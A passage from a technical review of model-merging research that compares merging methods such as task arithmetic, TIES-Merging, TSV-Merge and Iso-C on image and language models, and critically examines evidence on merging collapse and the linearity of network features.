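This is zero when the u's are orthogonal, even if v₁ and v₂ are identical, in which case every input that triggers the first task's change triggers the second task's just as strongly. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Marczak and colleagues' finding that task vectors with a small overall cosine can overlap substantially in their strongest singular directions.

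Gargiulo and colleagues' merging method, TSV-Merge, reduces this overlap:

1. Decompose each task's change in each layer.
2. With T tasks, keep roughly the strongest 1/T of each task's terms.
3. Collect the v's of all the tasks and replace them with the closest set of mutually orthogonal vectors. Do the same for the u's.
4. Add the resulting terms together, and add the total to the pretrained weights.

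*Model Merging* (2026) found that compression and orthogonalisation helped more in combination than their separate gains would suggest.

Marczak and colleagues start from the plain sum of the layer changes. Directions common to several related tasks build up in this sum and dominate it, while tasks with unusual directions, such as recognising cars or textures, have little influence. The researchers found that the share of each task's change lying within the sum's main directions correlated strongly (0.88) with the share of the fine-tuning gain that the merged model kept.

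The merging method Iso-C replaces all the singular values of the sum of the task vectors with their mean, so values of 6, 2 and 1 would all become 3. Iso-CTS also replaces the weakest shared directions with directions specific to individual tasks.

The table gives their results for CLIP ViT-B/16 on sets of 8, 14 and 20 image tasks. Consensus is an earlier method that removes weight changes important for too few tasks.

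| Method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 55.3% | 61.3% | 59.7% |
| Weight averaging | 72.2% | 69.5% | 65.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 75.4% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| TIES-Merging | 79.7% | 73.2% | 68.2% |
| Consensus | 79.4% | 74.4% | 69.8% |
| TSV-Merge | 89.0% | 84.6% | 80.6% |
| Iso-C | 90.6% | 84.8% | 79.6% |
| Iso-CTS | 91.1% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 94.6% | 92.8% | 93.2% |

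With 20 tasks, plain addition is only half a point better than averaging. The singular-vector methods are far better, but the gap between Iso-CTS and the separate models grows from 3.5 points to 10.8 as the number of tasks increases. For the larger ViT-L/14, the gap with 20 tasks is smaller, at 4.6 points.

Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches. They find directions that apply to all the tasks, and use a rule such as TIES-Merging only along the directions where the tasks' changes are similar in size. Where one or a few tasks dominate, they add the changes and scale the total. This improved 42 of the 44 combinations of model and method they tried. For ViT-B/32 on eight tasks, normalised accuracy rose from 71.8% to 85.0% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 87.0% with TIES-Merging. Marczak and colleagues report 76.5% for plain task arithmetic in the same setting, so part of the gain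 may come from a weak baseline.

### What exact additivity would look like

If weight disentanglement were exact, adding all the task vectors with λ = 1 would reproduce every fine-tuned model's accuracy, with no interference to repair. Flattening the singular values, as Iso-C does, would distort an already correct sum. Smaller coefficients and these repairs improve the results, so the task-vector claim holds only approximately.

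They do not show why it fails. The cause could be nonlinearity, or task vectors that affect each other's inputs, as in the earlier example f = wx, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. But Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic in CLIP also relies on the nonlinear part of the network's response.

Accuracy can also make addition look more exact than it is. Suppose the pretrained model scores the correct class 1 point below its nearest rival, and fine-tuning puts it 9 points ahead. If the response is linear, adding the task vector with λ = 0.3 puts the correct class 2 points ahead. The model then predicts the right label, but its margin is less than a quarter of the fine-tuned model's.

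*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), like much work on task vectors, chooses the coefficients λ on the tasks themselves and scores addition by the highest average accuracy that any choice achieves. This score shows that a useful combination of the task vectors exists, which is a weaker result than predicting the combined model's behaviour from the separate models.

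The evidence is also limited to models fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint, mostly with small weight changes, and it is strongest for image classifiers. For the six language models that Wang and colleagues tested, plain task arithmetic kept from 69.6% to 94.2% of the fine-tuned models' performance.

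## Large-scale tests of when merging fails

Most of these merging results come from models that researchers fine-tuned themselves, for clearly separate tasks. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) instead merged models that other people had published. They took four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, where the last number gives billions of weights) and twelve fine-tuned versions of each. The versions of the smallest Llama include models for mathematics, programming, home automation and judging offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. One had extra safety training, and another was modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests.

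For each base model, they merged 15 random sets each of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, and then all twelve. They scored every merged model on 16 benchmarks of general ability, such as science questions, medical questions and multi-step reasoning. The aim was a better general model, so the main comparison is with the base model rather than with each fine-tuned model on its speciality.

Two of the six merging methods, Model Stock and Subspace Boosting, have not yet been described in this report. Model Stock moves from the base model towards the average of the fine-tuned models, and stops closer to the base model when their task vectors point in very different directions. Subspace Boosting raises the smaller singular values of the merged weight change, and Hitit and colleagues applied it on top of task arithmetic and TIES-Merging. The table gives the mean change in accuracy from the base models,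 whose accuracy averaged 55.3%.

| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models | Ten-model merges that beat the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 | 100% |
| Task arithmetic + Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 | 98% |
| TIES-Merging | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 | 80% |
| TIES-Merging + Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 | 100% |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 | 80% |
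| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 | 7% |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 | 0% |

Hitit and colleagues conclude that plain task arithmetic is the only method with reliable gains. TIES-Merging with Subspace Boosting also beat the base model in nearly all the larger merges, but only by about a third of a point. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which did well on CLIP, made the language models worse, and the harm grew with the number of models merged. Using Iso-C to merge all twelve versions of Llama 3.1 8B lowered performance by 8.8 points.

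The paper also reports that task arithmetic beats the best single fine-tuned model for three of the four base models, but the figures behind this can't be right. The paper lists 75% of the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 4B as better than the best one. It also lists that best version's score as 54.5%, below the base model's 55.3%, although a quarter of the versions beat the base in the main results.

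### Averaging under the name of task arithmetic

The software that Hitit and colleagues used divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of models. With their setting of λ = 1, the merged model is therefore

θ_pre + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n

This is the plain average of the fine-tuned models. With twelve models, it applies each task vector at only 8% of its full strength.

Accuracy barely changed as they varied λ from 0.1 to 1.9, but with twelve models this range only adds each task vector at about 1% to 16% of its full strength. At λ = 10, or 83% strength, accuracy fell sharply. When they stopped dividing by the number of models, so that λ scaled the plain sum, accuracy dropped quickly even within the usual range. The gains are therefore evidence for averaging task vectors, while attempts closer to full addition failed.

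The fine-tuned models were on average 1.1 points worse than their base model, and only a quarter of them beat it. If accuracy were linear in the weights, averaging the weights of all twelve would also give a model 1.1 points worse than the base, but the averaged model was 1.0 points better. The outputs could still be close to linear in the weights, because an ensemble, which averages outputs, can show the same kind of gain.

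The comparison between methods is also confounded by how far each one moves the weights. Task arithmetic, TIES-Merging and Model Stock generally moved the weights less than 50 from the base model in weight-space distance. TSV-Merge and Iso-C often moved them 100 to 300, and further in the 8B models. Averaging keeps the distance short because the task vectors are nearly orthogonal. The average of twelve orthogonal vectors of equal length is 0.29 times as long as each one, whereas their sum is 3.5 times as long.

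To produce such long changes, Iso-C must have started from something longer than the average, presumably the plain sum. Replacing singular values with their mean never lengthens a matrix. For example, a matrix with singular values of 6, 2 and 1 has a length of 6.4, and replacing each value with their mean of 3 reduces the length to 5.2. Hitit and colleagues report trying different values of λ for task arithmetic and TIES-Merging, but not for Iso-C or TSV-Merge, and they chose settings using the same benchmarks that they report. Smaller steps might have prevented much of the damage.

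They suspect that the newer methods need models with distinct roles. To test this, they merged three mathematics models and three medical models, all based on Qwen3, and compared the result with merges of each trio alone. On both subjects, the merge of all six scored about the same as the specialised merge, although Iso-C showed larger differences on the 4B model. This is weak evidence that a merged model can keep both skills, because heavily diluted averages all stay close to the base model and would score alike even if none had kept much of the specialists' skill.

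### Tasks that fail under every method

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, measured how much of each fine-tuned model's skill remains after merging. They fine-tuned eight language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and merged the eight versions of each model. For three sizes of Qwen2.5, the table shows the percentage of the fine-tuned model's accuracy lost on each task under plain averaging. The last column gives the smallest loss across the five methods tested and all three sizes.

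| Task | 3B | 7B | 14B | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.1% | 4.2% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| MNLI (implication) | 2.4% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 15.6% | 15.9% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| QNLI (whether a text answers a question) | 8.2% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 25.7% | 28.2% | 29.7% | 14.3% |
| RTE (implication) | 5.6% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
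| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 48.1% | 75.0% | 85.0% | 30.8% |

Cao and colleagues call such failures merging collapse. They name WNLI and MRPC as tasks that fail under every method, though MRPC lost only 5.4% in its best case. They also merged the Qwen2.5-3B versions two at a time and report that some pairs still collapsed, but do not say which.

The scores suggest that some collapsed models have stopped answering properly, which is different from losing a skill. On QQP, all five merges of the 7B model score exactly 63.2%, which would happen if they gave the same answer to every question. DARE reduces the same model to 0% on grammar and sentiment. Guessing would score about 50% on these two-answer tasks, so the merged model is probably not producing valid labels.

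WNLI is also a poor test. Its scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 71, the size of its standard validation set. The merged 14B model got 9 of these 71 right, far fewer than it would have by guessing.

The researchers also merged models fine-tuned from the 7-billion-weight Mistral using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They made 25 random groups of eight tasks. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its performance. Only one group kept the loss on every task within 10%.

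In statistical tests, the task had a very strong effect on the loss (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶ for GLUE), while the merging method had no significant effect (p = 0.58). Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and not on the method. But DARE was clearly worse than the other methods on some models, with a mean loss of 66% on Llama 3.1 8B against 22% for averaging. Averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, gave almost identical results on Qwen, so the study compares fewer distinct methods than it appears to. It also does not include TSV-Merge or Iso-C.

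Dilution could explain part of the collapse. The paper describes merging with task vectors as adding their mean, so with eight tasks, only an eighth of each vector is added. Even if the network were perfectly linear and the tasks did not interfere, its output would move only an eighth of the way to the fine-tuned output. That may be enough when the base model can nearly do the task already, but not when fine-tuning has to change its answers a lot. The paper does not report a control that adds an eighth of WNLI's task vector on its own, which would show whether the other seven tasks matter.

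### Predicting which merges will fail

If conflicting weight changes cause collapse, models whose task vectors disagree more should merge worse. Cao and colleagues tested this on the 28 pairs of GLUE models based on Qwen2.5-3B. They used four measures of weight conflict:

- the size of the difference between the two task vectors, relative to their total size
- the share of weights that the two tasks change in opposite directions
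- the size of the difference at those weights alone
- the cosine similarity of the task vectors

They also measured representational incompatibility, meaning how differently two models represent the same inputs. They took five examples from each of the eight tasks, passed them through both models, and calculated the average distance between the two models' last-layer activations.

None of the four weight measures correlated significantly with the merging loss under any method. The distance between activations correlated significantly with it under every method except DARE, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.006.

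The contrast is smaller than the p-values suggest. The paper does not report the correlations, but if each test used all 28 pairs, p = 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, and the best weight measure under plain averaging, with p = 0.098, had a correlation of about 0.3. The pairs are also not independent, because they reuse the same eight models and a quarter of them involve WNLI.

For merges of eight models, Cao and colleagues gave each task a difficulty score that rises as its model's activations get further from the others'. On GLUE, WNLI scored 4.89, QQP 2.51 and the other tasks between 1.47 and 1.78. The two tasks with the highest scores merged worst, but the score does little to distinguish the rest. MRPC and RTE had nearly identical activations and similar scores, yet MRPC lost 15.6% under averaging and RTE lost 5.6%. In one of the LoRA groups, tasks with low scores of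 1.62 and 1.94 still lost 30% and 40%.

The WNLI model is far from all the others, so its failure may depend little on which tasks it is merged with. Fine-tuning may have changed this model more than the rest, which would also make it lose the most from dilution.

The researchers also tried using the difficulty score to avoid collapse. In one LoRA group, a task had lost 71% under TIES-Merging. In two attempts, they replaced it with a task that had a lower score. Neither replacement collapsed, and the group's worst loss fell to 18% in one attempt and 19% in the other. But the second-worst task in the original group had lost only 16%, so removing the failed task accounts for most of the improvement.

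In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for predictors of merged-model accuracy across 190 pairs of CLIP models, with each model fine-tuned on one of 20 image tasks. They computed 28 measures for each pair before merging and fitted a weighted sum of these measures to the merged models' accuracy. To test the prediction, they left out all the pairs that involved one task, fitted the weights on the remaining pairs, and predicted accuracy for the pairs left out. They repeated this for each task.

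Zhou and colleagues were responding to a claim by Rahamim and colleagues (2026) that some models merge well whatever they are merged with. In the first version of their own paper, which covers four merging methods, pairs of methods shared an average of 46.7% of their most important measures. The measures' weights had the same sign for both methods in 55.3% of cases, only slightly more than the 50% expected from random signs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that how well models merge depends on both the method and the partner task.

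A revised version raises these figures to 64.0% and 79.3%. It drops one method, adds two others and a second CLIP model, and uses a fitting procedure that discards redundant measures. Some of the original disagreement may therefore have been noise. When measures overlap heavily, weighting them very differently can give almost the same predictions, so the disagreement does not prove that a pair that merges well under one method will merge badly under another.

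In the revised study, weight averaging, TSV-Merge and DARE had the same five leading measures, while task arithmetic and TIES-Merging shared a different five. For two models, weight averaging is task arithmetic with λ = ½, so any real difference between those two methods must come from the size of the coefficient. This again suggests that how far a merge moves the weights matters as much as the merging rule.

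The most consistent predictor was the distance between the two models' loss gradients, measured on ten examples per task. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under all five methods. Removing the gradient measures lowered the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy by 0.15 for ViT-B/16 and 0.13 for ViT-B/32, more than removing any other group of measures. Removing simple comparisons of the task vectors, such as their cosine, lowered it by only about 0.01. This small effect agrees with Cao and colleagues' result for weight conflict. Activation measures helped much less than in their study, adding nothing to the correlation for ViT-B/16 and 0.06 for ViT-B/32.

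Pairs also merged better when the strongest singular directions of their task vectors responded to similar inputs. This link was strongest for TSV-Merge, which is surprising because TSV-Merge treats such overlap as interference and removes it. Perhaps related tasks overlap because they need similar changes, so the overlap does little harm.

The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 on tasks left out of the fitting. Even at 0.70, the measures explain only about half of the variation in accuracy between pairs. The study covers only image classifiers merged two at a time.

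### What the rate-distortion bound says

Cao and colleagues argue that some models cannot be merged well by any method. Their proof draws on rate-distortion theory, the study of how much information is needed to reproduce a signal within a given error. Let Δ² be the largest mean squared distance between the activations of any two of the models on the same inputs. Then every merged model has a mean squared distance of at least

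Δ²/4

from at least one of the originals. The reasoning is simple geometry. If two towns are 10 km apart, every house is at least 5 km from one of them, and half the distance squared is a quarter of the square.

The theorem also gives an upper limit. If a layer has d activations, some weighted average of the models stays within

Δ² · d / (2(d+1))

of all of them, which is close to Δ²/2 for a large layer. The paper's introduction presents this second number as the smallest error possible, but the proof shows only that an average can do at least this well. The proven minimum is Δ²/4.

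The upper limit requires the feature claim to hold exactly, so that averaging the weights also averages the activations. Cao and colleagues infer this from linear mode connectivity, but linear mode connectivity does not imply it.

The lower limit doesn't need this assumption, but it does not show that any skill must be lost. It compares all the models on the same inputs, while a merged model only has to match each expert on that expert's own task. Suppose expert 1 raises an activation by 1 on task 1's inputs, expert 2 does the same on task 2's, and neither changes anything else. If adding both task vectors produces both changes, the merged model does each task as well as its expert. On an equal mixture of inputs, the two experts differ by 1 everywhere, so Δ² = 1 and the minimum error is 0.25. The merged model's error relative to each expert is 0.5, all of it on the other task's inputs, where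 it doesn't need to match that expert.

### Model size and the number of models

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* by Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) is the main early study of scale. According to Hitit and colleagues, it used Google's PaLM models, which are not public, with up to 64 billion weights. Song and Zheng also cite later work by Wang and colleagues (2025) that fits scaling laws to the benefits of merging.

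The newer tests do not show a consistent effect of model size. In Cao and colleagues' results, the mean loss under averaging fell from 29% to 20% between the smallest and largest T5 models, but rose from 13.7% to 19.0% between the 3B and 14B Qwen models. Nearly all of that rise comes from the 71 WNLI examples. Without them, the losses for the three Qwen models are 8.8%, 9.2% and 9.6%. In Hitit and colleagues' study, merging all twelve versions helped the larger Llama model more than the smaller one (1.56 points against 0.89), but helped the larger Qwen model slightly less than the smaller one (0.74 against 0.88).

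Averages of more models did better on Hitit and colleagues' general benchmarks, probably because the harmful side effects of individual fine-tuning runs cancelled out. But adding models also shrinks each task vector's share of the average, so a merge can improve general ability while losing the skills the fine-tuned models were trained for.

### Skills in combination

Testing a merged model on each original task separately does not show whether it can use the skills together. A model merged from a mathematics expert and a Bengali expert might solve problems in English and chat in Bengali, but fail at mathematics problems written in Bengali. Tam and colleagues (2024) built an evaluation to test such combinations. According to Song and Zheng, they concluded that many published gains may not carry over to these harder tests.

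Weight disentanglement does not cover problems that combine skills, because it assumes that every input belongs to at most one task. If one weight change lets early layers process Bengali and another lets later layers solve equations, a model might need both changes to answer a mathematics problem in Bengali. The whole benefit would then come from the interaction term. Success on combined skills is useful in practice, but it can therefore be evidence against the idea that the effects of weight changes simply add.

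### Chosen tasks and tuned coefficients

Reporting only the best merges can make merging look more dependable than it is. In Hitit and colleagues' study, about half of the two-model merges beat the base model, although the average effect of merging was close to zero. Anyone who tries several pairs and keeps the best will therefore probably find an improvement. Song and Zheng note that merged models make up a notable share of the top entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Such rankings show how well the best of many attempts perform rather than how well a typical merge does, and developers can select their merges using the same benchmarks that determine the ranking.

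The choice of tasks also affects how well merging appears to work. If a researcher had tried all 25 of Cao and colleagues' LoRA groups and published only the best, merging would appear to preserve performance on every task to within 10%. The eight image tasks in the CLIP experiments were not a random sample, and the researchers usually tuned λ on those same tasks.

Tests without tuning can instead underestimate how well merging works. Averaging eight models applies only an eighth of each task vector, well below the coefficients that often worked best for Ilharco and colleagues. To estimate fairly how often merging works, researchers would draw the tasks at random, tune every method equally on separate data, and score the merged model on examples not used for tuning.

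## Measuring linearity in a network's internal features

Even a fair benchmark of merged models is a weak test of linearity, because accuracy can stay the same while the outputs change nonlinearly. Comparing activations is a stricter test because a layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers for each input, and the feature claim can be checked against each one.

### Activations along the straight line

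In *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhou and colleagues call their version of the feature claim layerwise linear feature connectivity. Two networks A and B have this property if, for every layer ℓ and every α from 0 to 1,

c · f^(ℓ)(αθ_A + (1−α)θ_B) = α f^(ℓ)(θ_A) + (1−α) f^(ℓ)(θ_B)

Here f^(ℓ)(θ) is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and c is a positive number that can differ between layers and between values of α. The interpolated network's activations must therefore point in the predicted direction, but their overall size can differ from the prediction.

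For each test image, the test computes the cosine similarity between the interpolated network's activations and the interpolation of A's and B's activations. A cosine of 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. The cosine would be trivially close to 1 if A and B had almost identical activations, so the researchers also report the cosine between A's and B's activations as a baseline.

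The experiments used pairs of image classifiers that already had linear mode connectivity. Some pairs shared the first part of their training, which was 5 of 160 epochs for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 14 of 90 for ResNet-50 on a reduced version of ImageNet. Other pairs were trained independently and had their neurons matched, including ResNet-20s widened 32 times. At α = ¼, ½ and ¾, the cosines were close to 1 in almost all layers, while the baseline cosines were clearly lower.

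This baseline is easier to beat than it looks. Suppose the activations on some image are (10, 1, 0) in A and (10, 0, 1) in B, so their average is (10, 0.5, 0.5). An interpolated network with activations (10, 0, 0) would have lost both smaller features, but its cosine with the average is 0.9975. Its gap from 1 is 0.0025, compared with 0.0099 for the cosine between A and B. A network that copied A's activations would score the same. The gap must therefore be much less than a quarter of the baseline gap to be good evidence of interpolation. Zhou and colleagues show their values only in charts and describe the gaps as close to zero.

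Two other checks are more convincing. The gap at the midpoint was far larger for independently trained networks with a barrier between them, so the measure distinguishes connected pairs from unconnected ones. The researchers also joined the early layers of one network in a connected pair to the later layers of the other, and report that the combination works. This test depends on whether the later layers can use the activations they receive, rather than on cosine similarity.

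The feature claim held for all the connected pairs in the study, although low error on a straight line does not guarantee it.

### Two conditions for linear features

A layer multiplies its incoming activations by its weights and then applies the ReLU. Zhou and colleagues propose one condition for each step and prove that if both hold at every layer, the activations interpolate exactly, with c = 1.

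The condition for the ReLU is weak additivity. If h_A and h_B are a neuron's values before the ReLU in the two networks, it requires

ReLU(αh_A + (1−α)h_B) = α ReLU(h_A) + (1−α) ReLU(h_B)

With values of 2 and 4, both sides equal 3 at the midpoint. With −2 and 4, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. The condition holds for a given image when the neuron is on in both networks or off in both. The neuron can still be on for some images and off for others.

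The condition for the multiplication is commutativity. Let W be a layer's weights and H the activations that enter it. Swapping the two networks' activations must leave the total unchanged:

W_A H_A + W_B H_B = W_A H_B + W_B H_A

This is the same as (W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B) = 0. For example, suppose A has weights (1, 2) and activations (3, 4), and B has weights (1, 5) and activations (7, 4). The networks differ only in the second weight and the first activation, so each term of the product is zero. A outputs 11 and B outputs 27, with a mean of 19. The averaged weights (1, 3.5), applied to the averaged activations (5, 4), also give 19.

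If B's second activation is 6 instead of 4, B outputs 37 and the mean output is 24, but the averaged weights and activations give only 22.5. The gap of 1.5 is a quarter of 3 × 2, where 3 is the difference in the second weight and 2 is the difference in the second activation. In general, the gap is α(1−α)(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B). It arises in the same way as the interaction in f = a·b·x, where changes in two layers multiply.

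In the connected networks, violations of commutativity were much smaller than the differences between the weights and between the activations. This is weak evidence by itself, because the product of two small differences is always much smaller than either one. If a single weight and a single activation are each 10% larger in B, the study's measure gives 0.009 for the difference in weights and only 0.00002 for the violation, even though nothing cancels. The violations were also far smaller than in networks without linear mode connectivity, which is better evidence. The same comparison with unconnected networks supports weak additivity.

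Commutativity also explains why matching neurons helps. Weight matching reduces W_A − W_B, and activation matching reduces H_A − H_B. Minimising the product of these differences would target commutativity directly, but Zhou and colleagues show that this involves solving NP-hard problems.

### Models fine-tuned on different tasks

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested the feature claim on models fine-tuned from one checkpoint for different tasks. They call the result cross-task linearity. It requires the interpolated network's activations to match the prediction approximately in size as well as direction, so they also measured the length of the part of the actual activations that lies along the predicted direction, divided by the predicted length. If the prediction is (10, 0) and the network produces (8, 0), the cosine is 1 but the length ratio is 0.8.

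Their first experiments used small networks. They trained one on upright handwritten digits and fine-tuned copies on digits rotated by different angles. They trained another on five CIFAR-100 classes and fine-tuned four copies, each on five different classes. For the pairs of copies, the cosines and length ratios were close to 1 on images from both tasks. The paper shows the values only in charts.

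The pretrained checkpoint affected linearity more than the fine-tuning tasks did. When the researchers varied pretraining from 0 to 20 epochs, longer pretraining made the activations interpolate more accurately. Mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data had the same effect. Making the two fine-tuning tasks more similar or fine-tuning for longer changed little.

They also examined weight averages of larger image models, including versions of CLIP that Wortsman and colleagues had fine-tuned on ImageNet. In each of the later blocks shown, the averaged model's activations were close to the average of the individual models' activations. The resemblance between weight averages and ensembles therefore extends beyond the output to hidden layers.

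The baseline here is the mean cosine between the averaged model's activations and each individual model's. If the individual activations all have the same length and the mean cosine is positive, the averaged model's cosine with the average of those activations is never below this baseline. That cosine equals the mean cosine divided by the ratio of the average's length to the individual activations' length, and this ratio is at most 1. Only how close the values are to 1 therefore counts as evidence, not whether they exceed the baseline.

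### From adding weights to adding features

To apply this to task arithmetic, Zhou and colleagues treat the sum of two task vectors as a midpoint. Adding λτ₁ and λτ₂ to the pretrained weights gives the point halfway between a model with 2λτ₁ and a model with 2λτ₂. Cross-task linearity then predicts

f^(ℓ)(θ₀ + λτ₁ + λτ₂) ≈ ½ f^(ℓ)(θ₀ + 2λτ₁) + ½ f^(ℓ)(θ₀ + 2λτ₂)

For subtraction, it predicts that the pretrained activations lie halfway between those of the models with λτ added and λτ subtracted. Both predictions held well for image models and T5 language models with a coefficient of 0.4. Testing full addition (λ = 1) would require end models with twice each task vector added.

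The addition test can succeed even when the weight changes interact. For example, if f = (u + v)²x, with both weights starting at 0 and an input of 1, raising either weight to 1 gives an output of 1 and raising both gives 4, so the interaction term is 2. Raising either weight alone to 2 also gives 4, so the midpoint formula holds exactly. The subtraction test fails here, because either raising or lowering u by 1 gives 1, while the starting output is 0. If both tests succeed on the same inputs, the interaction is zero to second order. But the researchers ran the subtraction test only on each vector's own task, so the effect of τ₂ on task 1's inputs is still partly untested.

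Their most direct evidence comes from replacing activations. They added a different task vector to each of two copies of a pretrained CLIP model, averaged the copies' activations at the ninth block, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the pretrained model. The averaged activations worked well on both tasks, while the activations from either copy alone worked on only one. In a larger CLIP model, subtracting the activation change caused by a task vector lowered accuracy on that vector's task and left accuracy on the pretraining task nearly constant.

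Zhou and colleagues conjecture from these results that pretrained networks act approximately as linear maps from weights to features during fine-tuning. They do not claim that the linearised model at the pretrained checkpoint can replace the fine-tuned one. Their error bound grows with the network's curvature and the square of the distance between the two models, so it is weak when they are far apart.

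They also argue that cross-task linearity roughly implies weight disentanglement, but their theorem only splits the output into a sum of terms that each depend on one task vector. It doesn't require each term to vanish on other tasks' inputs, as weight disentanglement does. The allowed coefficients also shrink as the number of tasks grows. If cross-task linearity holds up to full-strength task vectors, the theorem allows coefficients of at most 1/9 for eight tasks.

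The proof assumes that if models A and B interpolate linearly, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. This fails for the network f = a·b·x with weights (a, b). The output is zero everywhere on the lines from (2, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 2), but it is x halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2). The assumption may still hold for fine-tuned models, where the researchers observed it, but it doesn't follow from the pairwise results.

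### What a high cosine can hide

An error too small to affect the cosine noticeably can still change the network's prediction. Suppose the last layer predicts one of two classes according to which of two activations is larger. If the activations should be (10.1, 9.9) and the interpolated network produces (9.9, 10.1), the cosine is 0.9998, but the predicted class changes. Conversely, a large error may be harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers' outputs.

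Fine-tuned models are especially likely to score well because their activations often remain close to the pretrained model's. In the earlier example with activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), suppose the pretrained model produces (10, 0, 0). If a merged model lost both skills and also produced (10, 0, 0), its activations would still have a cosine similarity of 0.9975 with the correct average. Subtracting the pretrained activations first removes the shared part and makes the failure obvious, because the predicted change is (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the actual change is zero.

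### Layers and whole models in Llama 2

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, measured changes from the pretrained model in this way. They fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 separately for mathematics, programming and translation. They then compared whole models with their individual layers, attention blocks, attention heads and MLPs (the blocks of a transformer that process each token separately).

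Their Non-linearity Score compares eleven evenly spaced models on the line from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones. For each pair, they divide the distance between the two models' outputs by the distance between the outputs at the ends of the line, subtract the fraction of the line that separates the pair, and square the result. A perfectly linear model scores zero. If the output has moved 80% of the total distance when the weights are halfway, the pair of pretrained and halfway models adds (0.8 − 0.5)², or 0.09. Whole models scored much higher than their parts, whose scores were near zero for all three tasks and both sizes. These values also appear only in charts.

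They also merged two or three models with various coefficients, up to full strength for pairs. For each part, they compared the change in its output after merging with the weighted sum of the changes from each model alone. The parts again came closer to linearity than the whole models. Their main measure averages the length ratio over all inputs before checking whether it equals 1, so a change that is half the predicted size on one input and one and a half times that size on another counts as perfect. A cosine measure, which checks direction, gave the same ordering.

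Dai and colleagues conclude that parts of a model can be linear even when the whole is not. However, they tested every part on activations from the pretrained model. In a merged model, each layer receives activations that earlier layers have already changed. The test therefore leaves out interactions between layers, a main source of nonlinearity.

Those interactions can be large even when every layer is linear in its own weights. Suppose a network has 32 layers that each multiply their input by one weight, and fine-tuning raises every weight from 1 to 1.1. Each layer would have a Non-linearity Score of zero. But halfway between the old and new weights, with every weight at 1.05, the final output would have covered only 19% of its total change, rather than the 50% expected if the whole network were linear. Dai and colleagues point out that a network can be nonlinear even when its parts are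 linear.

### Merging part by part

If a part responds linearly, solving a small least-squares problem gives its best merging coefficients. Dai and colleagues did this for each part separately, using 30 examples per task. The coefficients bring the merged part's outputs as close as possible to each fine-tuned model's outputs on that model's own task. The table shows the mean score after merging all three models.

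| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 48.65 | 50.14 |
| Weight averaging | 38.30 | 46.95 |
| Task arithmetic | 39.59 | 48.24 |
| Fitted coefficients for the whole model | 35.95 | 50.68 |
| Fitted coefficients for each layer | 42.68 | 50.80 |
| Fitted coefficients for each attention block and MLP | 42.88 | 51.05 |
| Fitted coefficients for each head and MLP | 8.16 | 22.59 |

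Almost all of the 7B model's improvement over task arithmetic came from mathematics, where its score rose from 22.3 to 32.0. TIES-Merging reached 42.12 without measuring linearity. With only two models, the method based on attention blocks and MLPs beat task arithmetic in three of the six cases. In a separate test on the 7B model, the method's advantage grew with the number of tasks, and with five tasks it scored 54.9 against 46.7.

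For the 13B model, fitting coefficients to the whole model gave most of the improvement with three tasks, even though the whole model was much less linear than its parts. But this approach was unreliable. On mathematics and translation together it scored only 18.9, compared with 66.1 for fitting coefficients to each attention block and MLP. On the newer Qwen2.5-7B, fitting coefficients to each block and MLP improved on task arithmetic by only 0.6 points with three tasks. All these models learned ordinary skills, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour more broadly.

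Heads were close to linear but merged worst. Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gives the same head different roles in different models, and that one merged head cannot perform them all. Linearity doesn't help when the tasks need different weights, as in the earlier example f = wx.

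## Training a linearised network as a test of the explanation

A simple explanation of task arithmetic is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network stays close to its linearised model, the first-order expansion around the pretrained checkpoint. If this held exactly, the effects of different task vectors would add without interacting. Several early papers on weight averaging and task arithmetic suggested this explanation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested it by comparing ordinary CLIP models with linearised ones.

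### The neural tangent kernel

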